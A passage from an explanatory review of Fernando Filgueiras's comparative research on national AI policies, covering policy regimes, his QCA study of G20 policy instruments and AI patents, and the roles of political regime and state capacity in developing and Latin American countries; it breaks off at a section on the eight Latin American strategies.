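# Fernando Filgueiras's comparison of national artificial intelligence policies and strategies

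## What does it mean to compare national AI strategies as policy regimes?

Fernando Filgueiras is a Brazilian political scientist who compares how governments make artificial intelligence (AI) policy and asks why their results differ. He works at the Federal University of Goiás and at Brazil's National School of Public Administration, the federal government's school for civil servants.

Filgueiras wrote most of his comparative papers in 2021 and 2022, while governments were publishing national AI strategies in quick succession. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for AI and explains, in varying detail, how the state will pursue them. By most accounts, Canada published the first in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 68 countries with one by the end of 2022 and 95 by the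 end of 2025.

Four papers make up Filgueiras's comparison. *The politics of AI* (2022) is about how democracy and autocracy affect AI development in 30 developing countries. *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regimes* appeared the same year in the journal *Global Perspectives*. In *Running for artificial intelligence policy in G20 Countries* (2022), Filgueiras looked for combinations of government tools associated with more AI patents. He and Tainá Junquilho studied Brazil's strategy in *The Brazilian (Non)perspective on national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2023). His later short book, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), is instead about the use of AI in policymaking.

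### Two kinds of regime

A policy regime is the set of ideas, institutions and interests through which a state governs a particular problem. For AI, the ideas include what a government thinks the technology is good for and what harms it fears. The institutions include the ministry in charge, the research councils and the data protection authority. The interests are those of the firms, universities and agencies that stand to gain or lose.

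A political regime is a country's form of rule, such as democracy or autocracy. A country has one political regime at a time but many policy regimes, such as one for AI, one for pensions and one for nuclear energy.

A country's form of government does not always predict the content of its AI policy. In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 analysis for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers sorted 56 national strategies by content and found Germany, a parliamentary democracy, in the same group as Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The two countries' strategies give similar weight to ethics, regulation, growth and the other themes that Antoine and Chalmers scored.

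Filgueiras also needs the distinction because, in *The politics of AI*, he treats the political regime as a possible cause of AI results. If "autocratic" were already part of the description of a country's AI policy, any link between autocracy and AI policy would be true by definition, and no data could disprove it. He does not always use the terms this strictly. He and Junquilho use "populist political regime" to describe the style of government under President Jair Bolsonaro, when Brazil was still an electoral democracy.

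A policy instrument is a tool that a government uses to reach a policy goal, such as a research grant, a public consultation or a regulation. In the G20 article, Filgueiras uses the policy scholar Michael Howlett's definition of instruments as techniques of governance that use state authority or deliberately limit it. A regulation secures compliance, while a grant or tax break gives a firm or laboratory a reason to do something it might not otherwise do. Governments seldom rely on a single instrument, so Filgueiras compares instrument mixes, the combinations that governments use.

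### The article on policy regimes

The full title of the 2022 article is *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regimes: Comparing Politics and Policy to National Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. Its entry in BrCris, a Brazilian research catalogue, lists five keywords (artificial intelligence, governance, national strategies, policy regimes, technology policy) but no countries, method or types of regime. Faveri and Bhasin cite the article but do not report its typology or where it places Brazil.

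Faveri and Bhasin criticise it as one of seven comparative works that, in their view, "largely documented common themes at a surface level" without breaking strategies down into their parts. They criticise all seven in one sentence and do not argue the point case by case. That criticism would be unfair to the G20 article, in which Filgueiras analyses AI policies instrument by instrument.

That article also describes what Filgueiras thinks a state governs with, and his description includes all the elements of a policy regime under slightly different names. He writes that institutions steer a public policy through a mode of governance made up of rules, instruments, actors, their interactions, and conceptions of values and ideas. Interests enter when a government picks its tools. Following other policy scholars, he describes that choice as a fight over efficiency and over how much influence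 each affected group will have once the policy is running.

Filgueiras later restated this idea more briefly with Junquilho, describing public policies as "institutional regimes" that organise the rules of the game so that a society can produce public goods and solve problems of collective action. These are problems that no one can solve alone and that everyone has some reason to leave to others. People design these regimes deliberately, to make each other's behaviour more predictable.

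### Strategies as shared ideas

Filgueiras and Junquilho explain the place of a strategy within such a regime using the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who treated institutions as statements that can be parsed like sentences. In her sense, a shared strategy specifies who does what and under which conditions. For example, ministries might pool their data before training a model because each expects the others to do the same. The statement becomes a norm if it includes a word such as "must" or "may", and a rule if it also includes a penalty for those who disobey.

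On this reading, national AI strategies are shared ideas that coordinate many actors, with or without the threat of sanctions. This explains why a government would publish a document that binds nobody. A strategy is shared only once universities, firms and other ministries act on it, so a minister's signature is not enough.

Filgueiras and Junquilho then list what a national strategy should contain: the causes of the problem, the public objectives, the instruments for reaching them, ways of monitoring progress, and arrangements for governance and for involving those affected. This list is a standard of good policy design and does not follow from Ostrom's definition, which describes a regularity in how people behave. A strategy could include every item without persuading anyone, and a vague one could still give researchers and companies a common direction. The difference matters because Filgueiras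 and Junquilho's later verdict on Brazil rests partly on missing contents and partly on missing engagement.

By the standard of the list, many other countries would be in Brazil's position. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and found that fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Their count covers what governments recommend in these texts. It doesn't show whom governments consulted while writing them, which is more revealing on Ostrom's view.

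### AI as an economic, security or rights issue

Filgueiras writes in the G20 article that "there is no defined concept for AI policy", and he distinguishes two meanings of the term. Some policies deal with the consequences of AI by setting ethical and regulatory standards, because automated systems can reproduce racial and gender bias, displace workers or extend surveillance. Other policies aim to produce the technology. Governments support research, help industry apply the results and try to increase the number of patents held at home. His working definition combines both meanings, describing AI policy as the set of government actions that expand the benefits of AI while keeping down its risks and costs.

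Filgueiras ties the production of AI to digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. His argument is roughly that globalisation has made states dependent on one another, and digital technology has become one way for outside powers to influence domestic politics. A few countries develop most AI, so the rest depend on suppliers they do not control. In his account, governments see this dependence as a geopolitical risk and try to reduce it by building their own AI industries. This has led to a race, which he dates from about 2015 and measures in patents.

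Filgueiras's two categories, the production of AI and the control of its consequences, do not match the familiar division into economic, security and rights issues. The first includes economic issues, such as productivity and competitiveness, and security issues, such as cyber war and foreign dependence. Rights fall mainly under the second. Data protection is harder to place. A European lawyer would classify it as a rights issue, but Filgueiras discusses it largely as part of digital sovereignty, as a way for a state to keep control of its citizens' data.

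Faveri and Bhasin provide counts that allow a rough check on which of these concerns governments write down. They coded each strategy for its goals, its approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and its principles, and recorded the passage that supported each code.

| Element of the strategy | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research (approach) | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI (principle) | 68 |
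| Building national capacity (goal) | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader (goal) | 59 |
| Human rights (goal) | 23 |
| National security (goal) | 15 |

The strategies treat AI mainly as an economic matter. Nearly every government also endorses ethical AI, but fewer than a third make human rights a goal, and fewer than half include respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", or adopting ethical language with little substance. Their coding shows that general commitments are more common than specific ones, but it can't establish that a government which writes only "ethical AI" protects people less than one with a longer list, since other laws may protect those rights.

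The low figure for national security is only limited evidence against Filgueiras, who puts geopolitical risk at the centre of the race. Faveri and Bhasin point out, with a Canadian example, that governments often cover defence in separate documents, and their data exclude strategies for a single sector. An economic goal can also reflect a concern for sovereignty, since a government may want to become an AI leader so that it depends less on others. This concern is more explicit in recent plans. According to Faveri and Bhasin, by 2025 governments revising their strategies were giving more weight to access to computing power and to sovereign data. Filgueiras's account of motives fits these newer documents better than those of 2019, when more of the 74 strategies came out than in any other year.

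Countries that frame AI in the same way can, however, still adopt different policies. *Digital Sovereignty and AI Governance*, a Brazilian preprint, compares Brazil's later AI plan with the American AI Action Plan and starts from the observation that both use the vocabulary of sovereignty but arrange policy in opposite ways. This is hardly surprising, since Brazil buys most of its advanced AI abroad and the United States sells it. Sovereignty can mean less dependence on foreign suppliers for Brazil and continued leadership over foreign rivals for the United States.

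Frames also change with the occasion. According to GIGA, a German research institute, American representatives at the 2025 Paris AI summit stressed national security and economic growth, in contrast to the European Union's preference for an approach centred on human rights. The European emphasis on human rights is less clear in the strategies themselves. Faveri and Bhasin found human rights goals more often in the strategies of EU member states than in the European Commission's own.

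### Other ways of sorting countries

If AI policy regimes are real, different researchers' groupings of countries should overlap at least a little. So far, researchers have mostly grouped countries by different criteria.

Some studies look at who governs AI. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, examined the strategies of a dozen countries for signs of hybrid governance, in which public authorities and private companies steer a technology together. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, based their comparison on the state's role. Both studies come close to the idea of a policy regime, because how ministries and companies divide the work depends on institutions and interests as much as on ideas.

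Other researchers compare what the documents cover. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development, and grouped countries with similar ratings. Antoine and Chalmers did something similar with eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the text of each country's most recent strategy by meaning, so two governments could get similar scores even if they used different words.

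Their four groups do not fit well with the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Britain and Australia, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. EU members are split between groups. France and Germany are in one whose strategies balance the themes but lean towards ethics and regulation, while Italy, Sweden and Denmark are with the United States. China's group, which stresses the economy and public services, also includes India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore. Finland and the United Arab Emirates are in a small fourth group whose strategies cover all eight themes only lightly.

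A weakness of Antoine and Chalmers's method is that the two axes on which they plot countries are not independent. The first measures the balance between ethics and regulation on one side and growth and innovation on the other, and the second measures the emphasis on delivery. Growth and innovation count towards both, so a country's position on the plot partly reflects the same language twice. The groups are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from the full profile of eight themes.

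Other analysts still group countries into blocs. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) traces increasingly divergent American, Chinese and European regulation to the stories each society tells about itself and its government. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, maps the positions of the United States, China, the EU and several "middle powers". These works and the text analysis can all be right, because two governments may write similar strategies and then pass very different laws or take opposite sides in a negotiation. The 56 texts provide evidence against the three-model map as a description of what strategies contain, but little evidence about how well it describes regulation or diplomacy.

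A more basic difficulty is that the strategies share so many commitments. Because 71 of 74 support national research, research support cannot separate one regime from another. A typology has to rely on rarer commitments and on differences of emphasis, which depend more heavily on the coder's judgement. Faveri and Bhasin call the pattern "divergence within convergence", meaning that governments adopt the same general language but differ on the specifics. They also maintain that strategies have grown more alike over time, but their evidence for this is weaker. They plotted the number of strategies with each element by year of publication, and, as they acknowledge, the totals rise and fall with the number of documents published, which ranged from 18 in 2019 to five in 2022. They also excluded 11 strategies because these were not in English, which limits the study as a global comparison.

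Similar texts may not reflect similar thinking. African strategies closely follow the African Union's continental strategy, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest, though they did not test this, that governments with little capacity to make AI policy may use it as a template. If they are right, the resemblance among those countries' strategies is better evidence of a shared source than of how each state governs AI.

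The comparison also depends heavily on which document is used to represent each country. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of 2025 and note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. Similarly, Brazil's most recent strategy may differ from the 2021 document that Filgueiras and Junquilho studied. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, avoid this problem by assessing each country's whole portfolio of official instruments, both binding and voluntary, but they cover only seven countries and do not try to estimate whether the policies work.

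A strategy text is good evidence of a government's ideas, weaker evidence of its institutions and poor evidence of the interests behind it. Filgueiras also used other sources, but never to cover all three parts of a regime in the same set of countries. He used the OECD's records of policy instruments for the G20, and ratings of political regimes and governance for developing countries. For Brazil, he and Junquilho looked at who took part in writing the strategy.

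## Which policy instruments go with more AI patents in the G20 study?

In the G20 article, Filgueiras tests whether the policy instruments a government uses help explain how many AI patents its country produces. He concludes that they do, and that more diverse mixes of instruments go with more patents. A simple count of the instruments in his data supports the second conclusion fairly well. His formal results are much weaker, partly because the patent scores they use change from one analysis to the next.

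### Countries, instruments and patents

Filgueiras compares 20 countries, using policy instruments and patent counts from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online database of national AI policies. His list includes two countries outside the G20, Spain and the Netherlands, and omits one member, Indonesia. The two additions matter little, since they had only 282 AI patents between them in six years.

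He codes 18 instruments as present or absent in each country and sorts them into four groups:

- Financing: institutional research funding, project grants, grants for business, centres of excellence, and government procurement of AI.
- Collaboration: networks and collaborative platforms, support for research infrastructure, and access to data and information services.
- Governance: public consultation, ethical oversight, awareness campaigns, standards and certification, coordination across government, and policy intelligence (gathering information about AI policy).
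- Regulation: advice to help businesses adopt AI, regulation of emerging technology, rules and incentives for labour mobility, and prizes or challenges.

This coding leaves out scale. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, puts public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 at $1.6 billion in Britain and $320 million in France. Filgueiras codes both countries the same way, as having project grants. A zero may also mean either that a country lacked an instrument or that the database had no record of it.

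The outcome is the number of AI patents published from 2015 to 2020. The OECD drew these from a Microsoft database and counted a patent if Microsoft's system had tagged it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. The United States had 34,588, just over half the total for all 20 countries. Japan had 9,395, South Korea 6,218, China 3,016, Brazil nine and Argentina none.

Filgueiras first normalises each total against the largest one:

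normalised patents = √(country's patents ÷ United States patents)

The square root narrows the gaps. China's total is about 9% of the American one, but its normalised value is 0.30.

He then lets a program called fsQCA calibrate these values, which means turning them into scores between 0 and 1 for how far each country belongs to the set of successful AI patent producers. The nursing study *How Does the Absence of Job Embeddedness Contribute to Nurses’ Turnover Intention?* explains that the program fits a logistic curve through three anchors: full membership (0.95), full non-membership (0.05) and a crossover point (0.50). Researchers should choose the anchors from theory and outside knowledge wherever they can.

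Filgueiras does not state his anchors, but nearly all his published scores are consistent with anchors of 1, 0.5 and 0. On that scale, a country needs a quarter of the American total, or 8,647 patents, to be more in the set than out of it. Only the United States (0.95) and Japan (0.53) meet that threshold. South Korea scores 0.39 and France 0.34, although he describes both as successes elsewhere in the article.

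To justify the scores, Filgueiras compares them with Stanford's AI Vibrancy index, which combines many measures of a country's AI activity. The two match poorly. Japan ranks second on patents but tenth on the index, behind India, Australia and Canada, and four of the countries have no index value. The index also counts national strategies, so it partly measures policy.

### How the method works

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) treats countries as members of sets and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. A condition is necessary if every country with the outcome also has the condition. It is sufficient if every country with the condition also has the outcome. Real data rarely fit either pattern perfectly, so researchers measure how close the fit is.

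Let X be a country's score on the condition and Y its score on the outcome. For a necessary condition:

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ Y

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ X

Consistency is the share of the outcome that falls inside the condition. Coverage is low when many countries have the condition without the outcome, in which case the condition may be too common to be informative.

In an invented example, three countries have outcome scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Only the first two have a project grant scheme, so their condition scores (X) are 1, 1 and 0. Taking the smaller of each country's two scores gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 1.5. The outcome scores add up to 1.7 and the condition scores to 2. Consistency is therefore 1.5 ÷ 1.7, or 0.88, and coverage is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

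The two figures swap roles in a test for sufficiency. Consistency then measures how much of the condition falls inside the outcome, so it becomes 0.75 and coverage becomes 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8 for consistency, the grant scheme in this example would pass as a necessary condition but fail as a sufficient one.

To analyze combinations, QCA groups countries with the same set of instruments into one row of a truth table. The program keeps the rows that are consistent enough with the outcome and simplifies them into a "solution", the shortest description of the successful combinations. Because Filgueiras's instruments are all coded 0 or 1, a row's consistency is the average patent score of its countries.

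A truth table for 18 instruments would have 262,144 rows, and 20 countries can fill at most 20 of them, so Filgueiras analyses each group of instruments separately. This is sensible, but he never tests a mix that crosses the groups, such as grants combined with regulation. Even in the financing table, the 20 countries are spread across 14 rows, 11 of which contain a single country.

### What Filgueiras found

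The three instruments that pass Filgueiras's 0.8 threshold for necessity are project grants, collaborative networks and public consultation, each with a consistency of 0.88. That threshold is lenient, and all three would fail the established standard. *Increasing medication assisted treatment in rural primary care practice*, a health study that uses QCA, gives that standard as 0.9 for necessity and 0.8 for sufficiency. Consultation is also too common to explain much, since 15 of the 20 governments consulted the public, including those of Brazil and Mexico.

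In the same passage, Filgueiras calls these instruments "sufficient causes" of AI patents, but his own figures contradict this. Read as tests of sufficiency, they show a consistency of 0.75 for project grants and networks and 0.54 for consultation. The instruments that reach 0.8 on that reading are labour mobility rules (1.00), prizes (0.90), procurement (0.88), business advice (0.83) and awareness campaigns (0.80).

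His four solutions are as follows.

| Group | Mixes that go with patents | Coverage | Consistency | Countries with these mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Project grants; or neither institutional nor business funding; or centres of excellence without institutional funding; or centres of excellence with business grants | 0.86 | 0.97 | 16 of the 20 |
| Collaboration | Networks and research infrastructure, without data access services | 0.14 | 0.53 | Japan |
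| Governance | All six instruments | 0.25 | 0.95 | United States |
| Regulation | Business advice, emerging technology regulation and labour mobility rules, without prizes | 0.25 | 0.95 | United States |

The last two rows have identical figures because each covers only the United States. The consistency of 0.95 is the American patent score, and the coverage of 0.25 is that score divided by the sum of all 20 scores. These figures reflect the large number of American patents, and any mix of policy instruments that only the United States used would have produced the same results.

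The collaboration result is even weaker. Its consistency is 0.53, which is the same as Japan's patent score and well below 0.8, yet Filgueiras says that the collaborative instruments explain the outcome "with high consistency". He also credits Japan's success to structures that widen access to data, although the solution specifies that data access services are absent.

### Three different sets of patent scores

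The financing result looks by far the strongest, but it does not follow from the published patent scores. In the solution, project grants are sufficient by themselves, with a consistency of exactly 1. That would require all ten countries that use project grants to have a perfect patent score, but one of them, Brazil, has nine patents and a published score of 0.05.

Readers can work backwards from the printed coverage figures to the scores the program must have used. For the financing solution, the 20 countries' scores add up to about 18 out of a possible 20, while the published scores add up to 3.8. In the test for necessary conditions, where the outcome variable has a different name, the total is 8.5. Filgueiras does not mention more than one calibration.

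If nearly every country counts as a success, nearly any mix of policy instruments will look sufficient. That probably explains why the financing solution covers 16 countries and includes Argentina, which had no patents. With the published scores, the solution's consistency falls from 0.97 to about 0.22.

The necessity results hold up better. With the published scores, the same three instruments still exceed 0.8 (0.82 for project grants, 0.83 for networks and 0.92 for consultation). But their coverage drops to roughly 0.2 to 0.3 because many countries with these instruments have few patents.

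Filgueiras also describes India inconsistently. He writes that it uses no financing instruments but achieves "interesting outcomes", which he finds counterintuitive. In the next paragraph, he places it in a group that uses no financing instruments "and produces few patents". India had 528 patents, more than Canada or Australia but less than 2% of the American total. Either description is therefore defensible, but they cannot both serve as evidence about financing.

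### Do more diverse mixes go with more patents?

Filgueiras's main conclusion is that a greater diversity of instruments brings better results. The solutions are an odd basis for this conclusion. In financing, China, South Korea and Britain use all five instruments, but the United States uses three and has far more patents. In regulation, South Korea uses all four instruments, but the successful American mix leaves out prizes.

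Adding up the instruments in his truth tables is a more direct test.

| Country | Financing (of 5) | Collaboration (of 3) | Governance (of 6) | Regulation (of 4) | Total (of 18) | AI patents, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 34,588 |
| Britain | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 2,881 |
| France | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5,177 |
| South Korea | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6,218 |
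| Germany | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 3,070 |
| China | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3,016 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9,395 |
| Turkey | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Brazil | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 528 |

Six countries use ten or more instruments, and each has more than 2,800 patents. Of the other 14, only Japan has more than about 1,000. Across all 20 countries, the rank correlation between instruments and patents is about 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good evidence of an association, but it does not show which instruments matter, or whether any do.

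Brazil is near the bottom on both measures. Its financing instruments are project grants and centres of excellence, and Filgueiras mentions calls for AI projects from FINEP, a federal agency that funds innovation. Its governance instruments are consultation and policy intelligence, the same pair as Italy. It has no instruments for collaboration or regulation. It published none of its nine patents in 2019 or 2020. The article still lists Brazil as a typical case for three of the four financing mixes that supposedly produce patents, although it describes Brazil's results as low.

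Brazil's record fits the claim about diversity, but having few instruments cannot fully explain it. Russia, which also has four instruments, had 190 patents, and India had 528 with only two instruments.

### Wealth, size and timing

National wealth may explain both the patents and the policy instruments. Rich countries can pay for laboratories and for the officials who run grant schemes, consultations and standards bodies. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* reports that high-income countries dominate the top of the more recent vibrancy rankings, and attributes this to their research spending, universities and digital infrastructure. Private money may also matter more than public instruments. According to Stanford HAI, the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

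Wealth does not entirely account for the association, since the rank correlation is still about 0.67 among the 12 countries on the list that were high-income throughout the period. But Filgueiras compares total patents without adjusting for population or the size of the economy, which favours large countries. Stanford HAI found that in 2024 South Korea had 14.3 new AI patents per 100,000 people, compared with 4.7 in the United States and 1.3 in Germany.

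The timing is also a problem. The patent counts begin in 2015, two years before the first national AI strategy, and patents published that year came from earlier research. Some of the policy instruments therefore probably came after the patents they are supposed to explain, though Filgueiras gives no starting dates for them. Causation could also run the other way, because a government with a large AI industry has more reason to regulate it and more firms to consult.

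Filgueiras acknowledges that the link between instruments and patents is indirect and that patent numbers depend on each country's intellectual property system. He adds that results depend on state capacity, how governments implement policy, political stability and public trust. The G20 analysis includes none of these factors, though he takes up political regimes and governance in his study of developing countries. He also notes that infrastructure and market reach create "almost 'natural' winners". If so, the leading countries might have led even with quite different instruments.

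### Patents as a measure of success

A patent count is a reasonable measure of how much AI a country produces, but not of how well its government controls the consequences.

The count also depends heavily on how AI patents are identified. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tested the classifier behind the American patent office's own AI dataset. Only 40.5% of the patents it labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found only 37.5% of all AI patents. They trained a better classifier and applied it to patents from both countries. By their count, the American and Chinese offices each granted roughly 650,000 AI patents between 2010 and 2023, and China has granted more each year since 2020. In Filgueiras's data, by contrast, China has fewer patents than France.

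Newer counts also differ. Fang and colleagues found 183,302 Chinese AI patents granted in 2023, while Stanford HAI counted 131,121 worldwide in 2024. Both show China far ahead of the United States. By Stanford HAI's count, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States received 12.1%.

Those shares would overturn Filgueiras's results. If China replaced the United States as the maximum in his formula, the American patent score would fall from 0.95 to about 0.36. The governance and regulation solutions, which cover only the United States, would disappear.

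A high count might reflect a government's targets more than its technology. *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, describes the sceptical view that subsidies and official targets inflate Chinese numbers. Fang and colleagues tested whether the patents have economic value by looking at companies' share prices when they received them. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both China and the United States. This counts against the view that China's AI patents are mostly worthless, although the test covers only listed companies. US patents still lead in influence, with 52% of the citations that AI patents have received from later patents, against 30% for China's, according to Stanford HAI, which cautions that citations are a disputed measure of technological impact.

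Patents up to 2020 are only a partial guide to which countries lead in AI now. They reflect American and South Korean strength, but understate China and India and probably overstate Japan. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable AI models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Japan, second in Filgueiras's patent data, is not among the countries it charts. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026. India, ninth on patents, came third in the 2025 vibrancy ranking, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*.

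Patents may also have become a poorer measure of the most advanced work. A company has to disclose its invention to obtain a patent. Stanford HAI found that industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, and that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold technical details such as their training code and the size of their datasets.

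## Do political regime and state capacity explain AI policy results in developing countries?

In *The politics of AI*, Filgueiras concludes that authoritarian developing countries did better than democratic ones at producing AI. In his later work on Latin America, he gives more weight to state capacity, meaning a government's staff, money, data and ability to coordinate. State capacity is the more convincing explanation, but the studies that support it evaluate documents and institutions, not how much AI a country produces.

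### The 30-country study

Filgueiras combined OECD data with the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, in which experts rate developing and formerly communist countries on democracy, the economy and the quality of government. He used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which lets a country count as partly democratic.

Filgueiras reports in the abstract that his findings point to "authoritarian countries performing better in producing AI development outcomes". The abstract does not list the 30 countries, identify the measure of AI development, or give consistency or coverage figures. These details matter in QCA, where authoritarian rule might be sufficient for success by itself or only in combination with another condition, such as a competent civil service. If it takes both, the result is as much about state capacity as about autocracy.

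The Bertelsmann ratings also make political regime and state capacity hard to separate. The index's democracy score includes a component called stateness, which covers whether the government has a working administration across its territory. A low score can therefore reflect a weak state as well as a repressive one.

Filgueiras considered regime and governance together in a smaller study of six national strategies, including those of Brazil, China and Russia, which is probably the article on policy regimes. According to Chiarini and Silveira's *Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial* (2022), he sorted political regimes into liberal-democratic, authoritarian and hybrid, and modes of governance into hierarchical and non-hierarchical. He concluded that a country's strategy depends on both. This conclusion concerns what governments write, not how much AI their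 countries produce, and it fits poorly with Antoine and Chalmers's finding that the German and Saudi strategies are alike.

### Other explanations for the authoritarian lead

China could account for much of the result. In Filgueiras's G20 data, China and Russia together had about six times as many AI patents as India, Brazil and Argentina combined, but those three democracies had almost three times as many as Russia alone. The 30-country study may use a different measure, and qualitative comparative analysis limits China's influence by treating every country as one case. But this helps little if the researcher scores each country relative to the largest producer, as Filgueiras did for the G20.

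Wealth is another possible explanation, as it is for the G20 results. In a student research project, Steinert (2025) analysed AI collaborations, patents and investment in 176 countries from 2013 to 2022, and found that the size of a country's economy and its level of development both had a significant influence. The Bertelsmann index covers Singapore and the Gulf monarchies alongside much poorer countries, so a sample drawn from it may compare rich autocracies with poor democracies.

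The United Arab Emirates shows how these causes overlap. In 2023 it released Falcon, an open-source language model that matched or beat models from Meta and Google on several measures. Zhang (2024) notes in Project Syndicate that analysts often credit state support and cheap energy for such successes. She adds that authoritarian government lets AI companies train their models on vast amounts of personal data. Only access to data depends on the political regime, since a rich democracy could also subsidise companies and electricity. The data argument is also stronger for facial recognition, where the state holds many of the pictures, than for language models, which developers train largely on internet text.

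The results also depend on which outcome is measured. If "AI development" includes surveillance systems, governments that watch their citizens closely will score well. Measures of readiness give a different picture. In a study described by the World Bank, ten high-income economies were better prepared for AI than the complexity of their economies would predict, and all but Singapore and Hong Kong are democracies. This does not directly test Filgueiras's result, because these economies are rich and the study measured preparedness rather than output.

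AI may also affect a country's political regime. Bownds (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, quotes the abstract of a paper by Chu and colleagues, who found that AI and communications technology had hindered democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. They argue that the technology generally helps rulers more than civil society groups because rulers have more access to state machinery. If so, some countries may be authoritarian partly because they adopted AI successfully.

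Even if the association holds, it concerns only output. It counts against the view that authoritarian countries could not foster technological innovation, which Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) says was common twenty years ago. It does not show that autocracies use AI well or that their citizens benefit. Filgueiras himself treats the authoritarian advantage as a danger. In *Inteligência Artificial e democracia* (2025), Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida warn that AI could make authoritarianism more competitive, because such regimes restrict developers less, and that it makes people easier to control.

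### Dependence in Latin America

Latin America is a better place to study state capacity because the eight countries whose strategies Filgueiras compares there are all electoral democracies. The difference between democracy and autocracy therefore cannot explain why their strategies differ.

In *Desafíos de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, Filgueiras (2023) builds on dependency theory, a school of Latin American economics and sociology. According to this theory, poorer countries remain subordinate because they export cheap raw materials and rely on richer countries for technology. Filgueiras argues that data have become another raw material. Latin Americans generate them, foreign companies store and process them, and the region depends on those companies for AI. He connects this to "data colonialism", the extraction of economic value from people's lives in the form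 of data.

Filgueiras's evidence is mostly about infrastructure. Latin America has 41 cloud providers, compared with 308 in Europe, and only 45.5% of its households have broadband. The number of providers is a weak measure of dependence because it doesn't account for their capacity or who owns them. Europeans worry about dependence too. In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) cites a 2018 official French report that warned that France could become "a data colony" of the United States and China. The difference is therefore one of degree, and Filgueiras does not say how much infrastructure a country needs to escape dependence.

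Argentina's experience suggests that a lack of equipment is not always the main constraint. Chiarini and Silveira, citing the country's own AI plan, report that 42% of the capacity in its national supercomputing network was idle in 2019. Those machines may not have suited modern AI, but newer ones could also sit idle if there are too few skilled users or funded projects.

In an earlier article in *Latin American Policy*, Filgueiras compared the region's design spaces, the political and administrative conditions that limit which policies a government can design. He seems to draw on that comparison when he argues in the 2023 article that political regimes, modes of governance and past technological choices narrow a government's options. But countries with similar constraints can still go wrong in different ways. He describes Argentina's strategy as bricolage, a patchwork of instruments that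 became inconsistent as policymakers revised it without reaching agreement. He describes Brazil's as non-design, with goals but no clear means of achieving them.

### Why cooperation is difficult

Filgueiras also blames institutional heterogeneity, a concept he takes from Ostrom. It refers to differences that make it harder for a group to reach a common goal or manage shared resources. He sees such differences between Latin American countries and also within them, where centres of technological excellence exist beside severe poverty.

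Filgueiras argues that regulating AI may hold back local development, but that a government that doesn't regulate has to accept the harm AI causes. Governments could reduce the risk to development by regulating together, so that companies could not move to a more permissive neighbour. But their interests differ. Brazil and Chile are building their own public digital infrastructure, while Central American and Caribbean governments rely more on partnerships with foreign technology companies and have more to lose if those companies leave.

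Filgueiras finds little regional cooperation in the strategies. Only those of Colombia and the Dominican Republic provide for it, and Colombia's does so in general terms. In October 2023, 20 governments in the region signed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI, which set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council. The governments could agree on principles more easily than on rules because principles required little of them.

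Researchers at Fudan University reach a similar conclusion about developing countries in general. They expect differences in capability, dependence and regulatory preferences to prevent a single bloc from forming soon, but consider looser cooperation on open models or local-language data more plausible. In Latin America, for example, Chile led the February 2026 launch of Latam-GPT, the first open-source language model trained on data from the region, as Deslandes (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence*. Differences between countries evidently do not prevent all collective action, though sharing data for a model requires less of governments than enforcing common rules.

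Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* is more hopeful than Filgueiras about starting late. It suggests that countries without old regulatory systems could "leapfrog" to better ones, whereas Filgueiras sees past choices limiting present ones. Brookings also acknowledges that the region lags in implementation, a state capacity problem that a late start does not solve.

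### What the eight strategies contain

Filgueiras divides AI governance into three levels: technical (data, infrastructure and algorithms), ethical (principles for developers) and regulatory (laws and rights).

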